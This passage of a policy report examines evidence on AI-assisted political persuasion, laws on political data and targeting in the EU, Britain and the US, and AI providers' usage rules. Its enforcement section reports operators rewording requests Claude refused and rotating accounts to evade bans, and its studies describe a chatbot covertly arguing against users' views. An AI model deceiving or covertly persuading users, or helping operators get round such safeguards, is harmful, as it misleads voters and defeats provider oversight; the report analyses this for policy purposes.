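| Tappin and colleagues | Characteristics such as party, using measured reactions to each video | The best single video | Up to 70% more effect |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness to experience | Advertisements that suited the person less | 0.01 to 0.08 on a five-point rating |
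| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine personal characteristics | A generic message by the same model | None detected (1.4 points worse) |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Stated opinion and reasons, or these with personal characteristics | The same models without the data | 0.4 points |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare tailored messages with different things. Simchon and colleagues compared messages that matched their readers with messages that didn't, so their gain includes the harm done by a bad match. GPT-4's messages on NATO show that this harm can be large. Messages tailored to the right characteristics beat those tailored to the wrong ones by 4.7 points, yet did worse than the generic message. Simchon's comparison would count this as a success for tailoring, but a campaign that could have sent everyone the generic message would have persuaded less by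 tailoring.

The data used to match messages to people also matters. Tappin's team knew how thousands of real people had reacted to each video, while GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to, say, a religious woman of 50 with a degree. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest it may have relied on stereotypes. Data on how similar people responded to the same message seems to be more useful than data on who someone is, or even what that person thinks.

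Stance detection shows only what opinions people express, which is less valuable than data on how they respond to a message. To learn how they respond, a campaign needs an A/B test, which doesn't require an opinion-monitoring dashboard.

### Vaccines and climate

Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023), in *Digital public health interventions at scale*, pooled 819 randomised experiments on COVID-19 vaccine advertisements that 174 public health organisations had run on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements cost about $40 million and reached 2.1 billion people. On average they shifted stated beliefs by close to 1%, at about $3.41 for each person influenced. At that price, the whole budget influenced about 12 million people, or one in 180 of those reached. The researchers also estimated a cost of $5.68 for each additional person vaccinated, but that figure is less secure because it depends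 on observational data linking survey answers to vaccination. The pooled result does not separate out how much opinion data contributed to these effects.

Climate advertising can change the views of people who seem least open to it. *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021) tested a month of online videos in two competitive congressional districts, with a sample of 1,600 people. The videos aimed to convince Republicans that climate change is happening, caused by people and harmful, and Republicans' agreement rose by several percentage points. These views are closer to the scientific evidence, so the campaign passes Zaller's test even though it singled out one party's supporters. The experiment measured the campaign's overall effect, so the videos might have worked as well on Republicans without targeting.

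*Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?* (Sorace, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) compared a single broad-appeal message with individually tailored ones in a British experiment. Each person in a nationally representative sample chose four times between two climate messages, which combined different openings and policies, such as bans, taxes, tax incentives and public investment. From these choices the researchers built the message with the broadest appeal, which opened with energy security and promised tax incentives and investment. They also trained a model to assemble a message for each individual.

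In a separate sample, 42% of people who saw no message supported net zero policies, which aim to end a country's contribution to warming, compared with 52% of people who saw the broad message. The individually tailored messages were more persuasive than the broad one only among people who already favoured climate action. Support fell more among people who saw the version the model predicted they would dislike than it rose among people who saw the version it predicted they would like. Sorace and colleagues conclude that the technique suits campaigns that want to turn people against a policy. A sceptical group could show each voter only the climate measure that voter most dislikes, without saying anything false.

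The experiment cannot distinguish responsiveness from crafted talk, because the result would be the same 52% whether a government dropped its unpopular bans or merely left them out of its messages.

GPT-4's messages on renewable energy raised support by at most about 1 point, because support was already very high and few people were left to convince. The same limit applies to all these methods. A campaign that learns from its monitoring that most people already agree with it can save the money it would have spent on persuasion.

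### How persuasive AI conversation has become

The largest effects come from conversations rather than advertisements. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed one of ten British policies by text with a human or an AI persuader, for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

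| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a prize of £1,000. For the second round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them. No individual human did better than the AI average by more than chance would explain.

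The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12.

The AI conversations also affected how much participants gave when they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

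Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on a new donation had disappeared.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who are using it for other things. They built an assistant like ChatGPT, which registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups. For one group, the assistant covertly argued against the user's stated position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy after eight weeks.

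The covert version moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is within the margin of error. The effect on a broader index of three questions was similarly small but just statistically significant. The open conversation moved support by 21 points, counting people who crossed into support. The 13 points in the British study are not directly comparable because that study used a different measure. On the average rating, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, which is close to the British result.

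Covert persuasion failed mainly because the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. The researchers chose basic income because it touches on jobs, money and AI, and they added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen to create more openings. Even so, the chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. People who seemed likely to give the chatbot more openings heard more about basic income but were no more persuaded.

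Part of the gap comes from timing, because researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended. Among people whose chats had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as the overall figure, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

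A company that hid its influence this way would fail the hidden-influence test and gain little. A campaign's text-message bot is different, because a voter who answers a text about a candidate has at least begun a political conversation.

### What an effect means for 100,000 people

Suppose the party with the mask rule shows a video once to each of 100,000 people, and the video has the average effect of advertisements in the 2020 races below the presidency, 1.2 points. The party would gain a net 1,200 people. If it first makes four videos and a test correctly identifies the best, that video should be about one standard deviation more effective than average, which would raise the effect to 1.7 points and the net gain to 1,700 people.

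The effect then fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after one month. If 40% of a video's effect also remains, and a rival party shows an average video against the rule to half of the same people at the same time, the rival wins back 600 people at first and 240 after a month.

| | Average video | Best of four videos |
|---|---|---|
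| Straight after watching | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| A month later | 480 | 680 |
| A month later, with the rival's video | 240 | 440 |

Testing nearly doubles the party's remaining lead, but adds only 200 people, or 0.2 percentage points. If the rival tests its videos too, it wins back 340 people instead of 240, and the party keeps 340. If the rival also reaches everyone, the two campaigns' effects cancel out.

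Even these numbers are too high for ordinary advertising, because people in a survey watch the whole video. The *Errata* put effects in surveys at about 100 times those of real advertising. Dividing by 100 reduces the 1,200 people to about 12 and the 1,700 to about 17. This conversion already allows for fading, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

Conversation looks far more effective if everyone takes part, but few people do. If all 100,000 people completed a conversation with an AI as persuasive as the one in the British study, 12,900 would change their minds straight away, and 1,900 of those changes would remain five to ten months later. But at about the reply rate that a text-messaging firm gave NPR, 100,000 texts would produce 1,000 conversations, which would change 129 minds at first and 19 in the long run. Personalising the conversations would add about 4 people to the 129.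 Doubling the number of replies would add another 129, so a campaign would gain much more from getting more people to reply than from personalising the conversations.

### Testing the whole feedback loop

None of these experiments used live posts. The researchers learned people's characteristics and opinions from questionnaires, and most used them once. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the assistant argued against each user's recorded position, which is close to using stance data, but that position came from a survey taken before the treatment. A campaign using stance detection would sometimes get the position wrong and argue against its own supporters.

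*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) tested one turn of the loop, with survey answers in place of monitoring, by simulating a targeted campaign during the 2020 presidential race. Some participants in an online survey saw one of five advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model used their answers to estimate which advertisement worked on whom, then chose advertisements for new participants.

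Running the loop many times is harder because the signal is weak. Rand told MIT News that a company selling goods on Facebook learns whether someone bought them, while a campaign rarely finds out how anyone voted. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.2-point gain in the example, a campaign asking a yes-or-no question would need about a million people in each of two groups. With 100,000 people, the campaign would mostly be reacting to chance. Platforms and the richest campaigns could do better, and larger effects, such as those of conversations, are much easier to detect.

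Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the persuasiveness of openly available models by 2.3 points, but that of commercial models by only about 0.6 points. A small model that anyone could run cheaply went from about 6 points to 9, as much as a far larger commercial model.

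Across the 2025 experiments, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A campaign that adjusted a chatbot only to increase measured opinion change could therefore mislead voters without anyone on its staff deciding to, and its persuasion would then fail Zaller's test. Voters would be unlikely to notice and stop it. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but participants could barely tell the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

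## Laws on political data and targeting, and how they are enforced

Voters who cannot tell that a chatbot is misleading them, or why a party showed them a particular advertisement, have to rely on the law for protection. Suppose a campaign finds a public post by a nurse in Dresden and infers from it that she opposes vaccine mandates. It stores that inference next to her name, uses it to choose which advertisement she sees, and publishes the advertisement. European Union law regulates each of these steps, but it mostly protects the nurse's data and does much less to protect her opinions.

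### Collecting the post and inferring a view

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered information about identifiable people since 2018, even information they published themselves. A campaign that copies the nurse's post along with her username therefore needs a legal ground. Private organisations often claim a legitimate interest. The draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, set out the conditions for this. The interest must be legitimate, the data must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not outweigh it. The collector must also tell people what it is doing, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A campaign collecting 100,000 posts would surely claim that exception, so the nurse would probably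 never find out. The draft concerns companies that gather training data for AI, and it does not settle whether people's rights would outweigh a party's interest in running a monitoring dashboard.

Inferring a person's political views is legally riskier than copying their posts. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs or health, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban also covers data that reveals such things only indirectly.

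A man sought €1,000 from the Austrian postal service for the distress he felt on learning that its algorithm had assigned him a strong affinity with a particular political party. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an unlawful inference does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Claimants must prove harm, though it need not be serious, so few people are likely to sue.

A campaign may be able to rely on one of several exceptions. It may ask for explicit consent. A party may process the opinions of its members, former members and people in regular contact with it, which would not cover a nurse who has never dealt with the party. Anyone may process what a person has "manifestly made public". If the nurse wrote "No to vaccine mandates" on an open account, this exception plausibly covers that statement, but it is much less likely to cover a view that software guessed from the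 jokes she shared.

The GDPR's preamble lets countries allow parties to compile people's political opinions for elections, with suitable safeguards. Spain passed a law in 2018 that let parties collect such data during campaigns, but its Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the provision the next year because parliament had not specified the safeguards.

Even where storage is lawful, the nurse has the right to see her record and to object to its use for direct marketing, but these rights help only if she knows the record exists.

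### Using the inference to choose an advertisement

A party that stores the inference lawfully still cannot legally use it to target online advertisements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets these rules for political advertising and, according to the European Commission, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. A campaign may use personal data to select the audience for an online political advertisement only if it collected the data directly from the person and the person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, the campaign may not profile people using their political opinions or other sensitive data.

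According to the preamble, sorting people by political belief counts as sensitive profiling whether or not the result is true, so a stance classifier breaks the rule even if it gets someone's views wrong. A campaign also needs a person's consent even if their post was public, and leaving people out of an audience counts as targeting.

Berlin's data protection commissioner (BlnBDI, 2025) explains that parties may still write to their members, former members and newsletter subscribers. But this European Union exemption ends if the party uses personal data to select further among those readers. For example, a party that sends its subscribers a paragraph on vaccine mandates can't send a softer version only to those it believes are sceptical.

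The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, separately bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), this ban applies even where the GDPR would permit the processing.

It is uncertain how regulators will draw the line in practice between "permissible personalisation and prohibited profiling" (EDPB, 2026). Five months after the political advertising rules took full effect, the EDPB was still preparing its guidance and asked companies how the market usually made this distinction.

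The publisher of a paid political advertisement must label it and disclose its sponsor, its cost and whether it was targeted. Whoever controls the targeting must explain which groups they chose and why, and whether they used AI. Journalists, approved researchers and rival parties can request this information. These details would supply some of the evidence missing from advertising archives, but would not show whether a dashboard had suggested the wording. The labelling rules do not cover posts unless someone paid to have them written or promoted. The regulation also does not regulate the content of advertisements, so a correctly labelled advertisement can make a misleading claim and still comply.

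### How regulators handled earlier targeting

The best-documented decision concerns the European Commission. In September 2023, its home affairs department advertised on X in support of a bill on detecting child sexual abuse material. Critics said the bill would force services to scan private messages. According to Euronews (2023), the privacy group noyb complained that the campaign had used people's political views and religious beliefs.

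The Commission had targeted the posts at the Netherlands, whose position it wanted to change, and excluded users interested in terms such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Alternative für Deutschland" and "Christian". noyb argues that these keywords served as proxies for political opinions and left an audience of liberal and left-wing users. The Commission replied that the EU treaty authorises it to inform the public. heise online's *Advertising for chat control* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, rejected this defence because the Commission had no explicit consent and a general duty to inform does not justify microtargeting. The supervisor held the Commission responsible even though X sorted the users. It issued a reprimand rather than a fine because the Commission had stopped.

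The decision came in December 2024, more than a year after the advertisements ran. It shows how much data law differs from the two tests of manipulation, because the Commission's breach would have been the same if every word promoting its proposal had been accurate and balanced. Still, the campaign came close to hidden influence, since neither the people who were shown the advertisements nor those who were filtered out could easily have known that the filter existed.

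German parties have not received even a reprimand. In March 2023, noyb filed complaints against six of them over Facebook advertisements in the 2021 federal election. Dark Reading's *Bundestag Bungle* describes one case in which the liberal FDP showed two groups messages that are hard to reconcile. It told people with "green" interests that it wanted more climate protection through a state limit on carbon dioxide, and promised frequent travellers that it would tackle challenges such as climate change without state measures or bans.

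Berlin's regulator opened further investigations into the FDP, but noyb's *C061-06 Partei DIE LINKE*, the log of the complaint against the Left Party, lists that case as still pending after a request for an update in March 2026. Germany had held another federal election by then. A ruling that comes after the next election can still punish a party, but it is too late to help the voters whom the advertisements misled.

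### Meta and Google leave the market

Online political advertising in Europe was extensive before the new regulation took effect. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) counts more than 110,000 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by 968 candidates and 453 parties in the three months before the 2024 European election, excluding France and Portugal. On 6 October 2025 Meta stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue advertisements in the EU. In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), it blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Google also withdrew from political advertising in the EU, though politicians can still publish unpaid posts.

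Some political advertisements continued to appear. Michael Sirivianos and Andreas Andreou searched the advertising libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of candidates and parties in Cyprus's 2026 parliamentary election. They told Tech Policy Press, in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, that political advertising was "not yet a well policed environment". Their search would miss advertisements about issues that named no candidate or party, so their count is probably too low. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* reported that Irish politicians were still advertising on Meta and that the company rejects such advertisements when it learns of them.

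Campaigners adapted faster than many had feared. For *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) interviewed staff from several parties in three German state elections. The parties had moved money into events, posters, regional newspapers and better videos, and Saxony-Anhalt alone had 40,000 more posters than at the previous election. Many missed being able to choose a region, which had let candidates advertise only to people in their own constituency. Dachwitz did not approach the far-right AfD, so the interviews leave out the party that others think gained most.

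Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) makes that case with spending data. Parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75%, roughly €400,000, while the Greens spent about ten times as much and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats about five times as much each. Who Targets Me infers that the withdrawal "probably helped shape the result" in Saxony-Anhalt. The spending figures show which parties lost the most advertising, but not how many votes it had been winning them. That number may be very small if real advertising is as weak as the experiments suggest.

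In Hungary, Google and Meta's withdrawal from political advertising hurt the government's side. Politicians, agencies and media tied to the government paid for 87% of the roughly €10.6 million spent on Google and Meta advertisements in the first nine months of 2025, according to *The Houdini Ads*, from the European Digital Media Observatory. In the run-up to the April 2026 election, deepfake videos attacking the opposition spread online, some of them as Facebook advertisements that got past the ban. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes the platforms' enforcement failures there as systemic. Even so, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that the Hungarian fact-checkers at Lakmusz thought the withdrawal's effect was positive overall, because it had disrupted the ruling party's propaganda.

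Nobody has yet estimated the withdrawal's effect on votes with a proper comparison. The ban began across the whole EU at once, so no member state can serve as a control group. Campaigns can no longer use the platforms' tests of paid messages to measure reactions cheaply, so they now depend more on unpaid posts and the likes and angry comments those posts attract. Researchers have lost most of the archive that let them compare what different voters saw.

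### The AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists high-risk uses. Point 8(b) covers AI systems meant to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools that organise or optimise campaigns "from an administrative or logistical point of view".

A chatbot that texts voters on a candidate's behalf is therefore probably high-risk. Its maker will have to assess risks, document the system, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A dashboard that shows campaign staff where anger about vaccine mandates is rising is not on the list, because voters do not see it. Under the Act, a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk, but that rule does not apply to systems that point 8(b) excludes.

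Some software falls between these two. Voters will read a slogan that a program writes from the dashboard's findings, even if a staff member approves it first. When a program ranks voters by how persuadable they seem, only staff see the list, but it determines who gets the message. The example about administration suggests that legislators had more routine tools in mind. A vendor will still argue that the test is whether voters see the output, and the wording makes that a reasonable argument.

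The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, so they will not apply during France's presidential election in the spring of 2027.

The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It forbids AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently and someone suffers, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. The ban includes an element of each definition of manipulation, a hidden or deceptive method and a changed decision, but it is narrower than either because it also requires harm. A regulator would have to argue that being led to vote for a different party is a significant harm. It would also need evidence that the technique changed decisions,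 which is hard to get when an advertisement changes the vote of one viewer in a hundred.

The ban does not cover a dashboard on its own, because it applies no technique to anyone. The Act does ban systems that deduce individuals' political opinions from biometric data such as their faces, but it has no equivalent rule for deducing those opinions from what people write.

### Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's text after leaving the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 lets registered parties process people's political opinions without consent if they need to for campaigning, fundraising, surveys or casework. This does not cover processing likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and people can object in writing. A British party could record that a nurse in Leeds opposes vaccine mandates, while a campaign group that is not a registered party would need another exception. Britain has no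 equivalent of the EU's limits on targeting, but since November 2023 digital campaign material has had to name its promoter.

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Information Commissioner's Office audited the parties and told them to be clearer with voters, especially when they combined several sources to profile people or used personal data to target them on social media. Its penalties in related cases were modest.

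| Year | Organisation | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Lifecycle Marketing, which ran the parenting club Emma's Diary | Sold data on more than a million people for use in Labour's 2017 campaign | £140,000 fine |
| 2019 | Vote Leave | Sent 196,154 texts without proof of consent | £40,000 fine |
| 2021 | Conservative Party | Estimated the ethnicity or religion of 10 million voters from their names | Unlawful, the commissioner told MPs; the party deleted the data; no fine |
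| 2021 | Conservative Party | Sent 51 marketing emails to people who had not agreed to them | £10,000 fine |

The Conservatives were fined about £196 for each unwanted email but were not fined for guessing the background of 10 million people. The party's deletion of those guesses presumably counted in its favour, but the difference also reflects how regulators learn of breaches. People notice unwanted emails and complain, whereas nobody complains about an inference in a database until an auditor finds it.

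### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have passed their own. Virginia's would offer little protection against political monitoring, because it exempts political organisations by name and excludes information that people have made available to the general public. A public social media post would therefore fall outside the law even if a company had collected it. California's law applies to businesses run for profit, which leaves out parties and candidates' committees. Its list of sensitive data includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions. Colorado's law does not exempt nonprofits as a class, so it may reach some advocacy groups.

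More than half of US states have laws on deepfakes in elections. These laws regulate what a fake video depicts and whether it carries a label, so they place no extra restriction on a campaign that uses opinion monitoring to decide which fake would do the most damage. Some are also vulnerable to legal challenge. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one for violating free speech and the other because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

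### Counting posts without names

In all three places, the least regulated step is aggregate monitoring that names no one. Suppose the software in Dresden deletes the posts and usernames and keeps only one finding, that 58% of the local posts taking a side oppose vaccine mandates. The GDPR applied while the software held the posts, but data protection law no longer covers the figure once it is truly anonymous. The GDPR would still apply if the figure came from four messages from one village whose authors the neighbours could identify.

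Some organisations choose to work this way. The EU's disease control agency, ECDC, searches social media posts by keyword. Its *Information on social media monitoring for epidemic intelligence purposes* explains that the agency anonymises the data, except for data from official sources, before adding it to its surveillance platform. A party could do the same and still have everything it needs for a chart.

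From then on, the party can use the figure as it likes. It can reconsider the mandate, stop mentioning it, or test new names for it until one sounds harmless. It can also put up posters in the towns where people are angriest, because the EU's targeting rules apply only when a campaign processes personal data. Its monitoring supplier may not have to disclose anything, since the EU exempts "purely ancillary services" that have no direct influence on an advertisement's content. A company that only delivers charts would probably be exempt, while one that recommends a slogan might count as a provider of political advertising services and have to keep records for seven years. No regulator appears to have ruled on such a case.

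This gap matters because campaigns can often find a persuasive message using only anonymous data. In the British net zero experiment, a single broad message won support without tailoring. The EU's rules usefully limit the spread of contradictory promises to small audiences, but they barely restrict crafted talk.

### The case against tighter rules

It would be hard to write a rule on aggregate monitoring that didn't also restrict ordinary reading of public posts. Newspapers report what people are saying online, health agencies count questions about vaccines, and academics study both. A politician who learns from public posts that a policy is hurting people is doing what voters generally want. In the United States, such a rule might not survive in court. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing.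 The Court treated restrictions on the information as restrictions on speech, and political campaigning has stronger protection than drug marketing.

Another objection is that compliance is hard for small campaigns. To target lawfully in the EU, a party has to publish a policy on its methods, keep records of the parameters it used, explain them with each advertisement, and assess the risks every year. This is harder for a local candidate, who may have one volunteer, than for a large party with lawyers. Since the platforms withdrew, even candidates willing to comply can't buy the advertisements. *Meta and Google’s Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe*, by Who Targets Me, warns that a local politician's unpaid posts in Paris will reach voters in Perpignan, and that charities will lose a way to find supporters. An opinion article in Euronews (2025) adds that the restriction also applies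 outside election periods, whenever an organisation wants to influence legislation.

In *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, Who Targets Me argues for a narrower law that would bring the platforms back to political advertising, rather than a return to the old market. The law would keep disclosure and advertiser verification but drop most of the rules on targeting. That would restore the archive and help small campaigns, but it would also bring back the audience selection that made the FDP's contradictory advertisements possible.

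Dachwitz, in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), blames Meta and Google. He argues that they banned political advertising out of calculation instead of complying with the law, and that politicians should demand more democratic social media, not the return of the advertisements. An earlier dispute gives his argument some support. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) reports that in 2019 Facebook's own rules stopped European parties from advertising across the EU. Three weeks after EU institutions complained, Facebook announced temporary exemptions. The company could evidently adjust its systems quickly when it wanted to, although granting an exemption is much easier than rebuilding the way it selects audiences.

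It is also unclear whether small parties lost out overall. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that larger parties have more money for advertisements, so a ban could narrow their advantage if platforms enforced it. The claim that tighter rules favour big parties is therefore stronger when it concerns paperwork than when it concerns the loss of advertising.

The European Commission has begun to respond to the complaints. Its *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a meeting on 4 November to review early experience and make compliance easier. Days later, The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity* (2026) reported a consultation on new election guidelines for the largest platforms, with a focus on generative AI. Those guidelines concern the platforms' duties, so they would not apply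 to a party's private dashboard.

Requiring disclosure would be less restrictive than a ban. British parties already have to declare their election spending, which allowed Dommett to compare how much they spent on polling. They could also be required to list any opinion monitoring, with the supplier's name and the subjects tracked. This would take a small party a few minutes and would not limit anyone's speech. If a party had tracked opposition to vaccine mandates, for example, voters could see this and compare the date of the monitoring with the date the party changed its slogan.

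## Provider rules and tests of protective measures

A campaign that monitors public opinion depends on companies for the posts it analyzes, and usually for the software that labels them. Those companies can set conditions on use without waiting for legislation, and several have. Their rules cover some uses that the law does not, but the companies see little of what customers do with the results.

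### What X lets developers infer

X sells developers access to its posts. X's *Restricted Use Cases* prohibits them from inferring or storing a user's political affiliation or beliefs, sorting users into groups by psychological type, or tracking protests and rallies. Developers need a user's explicit consent to link an account to an outside record, such as an entry in a voter file. Without that consent, they may use only public information or what the person gave them, and only for a purpose the person would expect.

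X permits aggregate analysis that stores no usernames, account numbers or other personal data. This protects privacy but makes the estimates worse. To count each author once, an analyst needs a list of the accounts already counted. A firm could keep this list for one batch of posts and then delete it, but the following week it could not tell whether the same people were posting again.

It is also unclear who may use this exception. In its shorter developer guide, X says it may be allowed "for research purposes", which might not cover a party's dashboard. The same guide prohibits using X data to train machine-learning models, apart from X's own Grok. Taken literally, that would rule out training even a small stance classifier on labelled posts, although *Restricted Use Cases* mentions only large general-purpose models.

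X may audit a developer once a year, and it permanently suspends those who scrape (copy posts from the website without using the official service). An audit can reveal what a firm stored, but X has no contract that lets it audit a firm that scrapes through an intermediary. Profiling also takes little data. When Sucu and colleagues built political profiles from forum posts, ten posts per person gave 66% accuracy, and fifty gave only 70%. A campaign could copy ten posts per person by hand or take them from a network with looser rules.

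### What AI companies allow campaigns to do

OpenAI used to test how persuasive new models were before releasing them. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would instead handle this risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban political campaigning, lobbying and the profiling of individuals. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning narrowly, as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still summarise polls for internal use, analyse trends, and brainstorm slogans that a person will deliver.

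The party with the mask rule could therefore give ChatGPT its dashboard data and ask for a better slogan for the candidate's speech. It could not ask which shop workers should receive the slogan, or have ChatGPT write a separate version for each group, even if a staff member checked every one. OpenAI thus permits crafted talk but bans microtargeting. The party also could not use OpenAI's models to run texting bots, as some American campaigns now do. Judging by the experiments, the ban on bots removes a much larger source of persuasion than the ban on tailoring. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), advertisers also may not run political advertisements on its platform during this election cycle.

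Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has by contrast narrowed its rules on political use. In June 2024 it prohibited users from soliciting votes, money or public support for a political entity. After users complained that these blanket rules got in the way of policy research and political writing, Anthropic replaced them in 2025 with a ban on deceptive uses and on "voter and campaign targeting". Its current *Usage Policy* no longer names voter targeting. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, dates this version to 12 November 2026.

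| Use | X | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting opinions without names | Allowed if the developer stores no personal data | Allowed | Allowed |
| Inferring one person's politics | Banned | Banned as profiling | Banned from biometric data, or as part of tracking someone without consent |
| Choosing which voter gets which message | Bans individual profiling | Banned | Not named in the current policy |
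| Bots that message voters | Only with the user's consent | Banned | Must disclose that they are AI |
| Fake supporters | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Anthropic's rules resemble the hidden-influence test because they prohibit fake personas, concealed sponsors and bots that pass as human. They also prohibit misleading political claims. A party that openly sent different groups different, accurate messages might comply with Anthropic's rules while breaking OpenAI's. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust its restrictions for some government customers, so a ministry's terms might differ from a party's.

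### Evidence of enforcement

AI companies can see what users ask their models to do, so they can observe parts of covert campaigns that outsiders can't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the removal of an account that had used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic linked the platform to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it. The software used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies along divisions of race, religion and royalty, and ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. Claude refused several requests, but the operator reworded them and kept building. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread into genuine communities.

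Another network, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, combined monitoring with influence. Its operators scraped more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran by city, age, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to them. They also had Claude impersonate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts.

These cases also show that people can get round a ban by switching accounts or providers. A man in Bangladesh who was producing fake news for an opposition party's supporters rotated through 29 Claude accounts. An operator in Kenya wrote posts in batches of 50 to look like spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic found this operator only after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Unless companies share information, each has to detect the activity for itself.

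Downloadable models are a harder problem because no company sees the prompts. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* raised this concern about the "Peer Review" accounts. Detection can also come late. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Chinese officials used Claude to rate how politically sensitive posts were and to pick people for closer monitoring or coercive questioning. One religious affairs office had reduced many teams of analysts to a single office, which used AI to produce thousands of investigations a month.

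Ordinary campaigns can evade the rules even more easily. If a staff member asks for a speech slogan and then pastes it into 100,000 text messages, the request looks the same as a permitted one. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic acknowledges that its examples are not typical misuse. The published cases are good evidence that AI companies act against covert operations, but they don't show what share the companies catch or whether lawful campaigns follow the targeting rules.

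### Researchers' warnings and licences

In the ethics statement for their stance dataset DimStance, Becker and colleagues warn that governments could use stance detection to find and persecute opponents of a policy. They also describe its use for manipulation, in which someone who cares deeply about an issue is "bombarded with carefully doctored information" to make them more polarised. They prohibit commercial and government use of their data.

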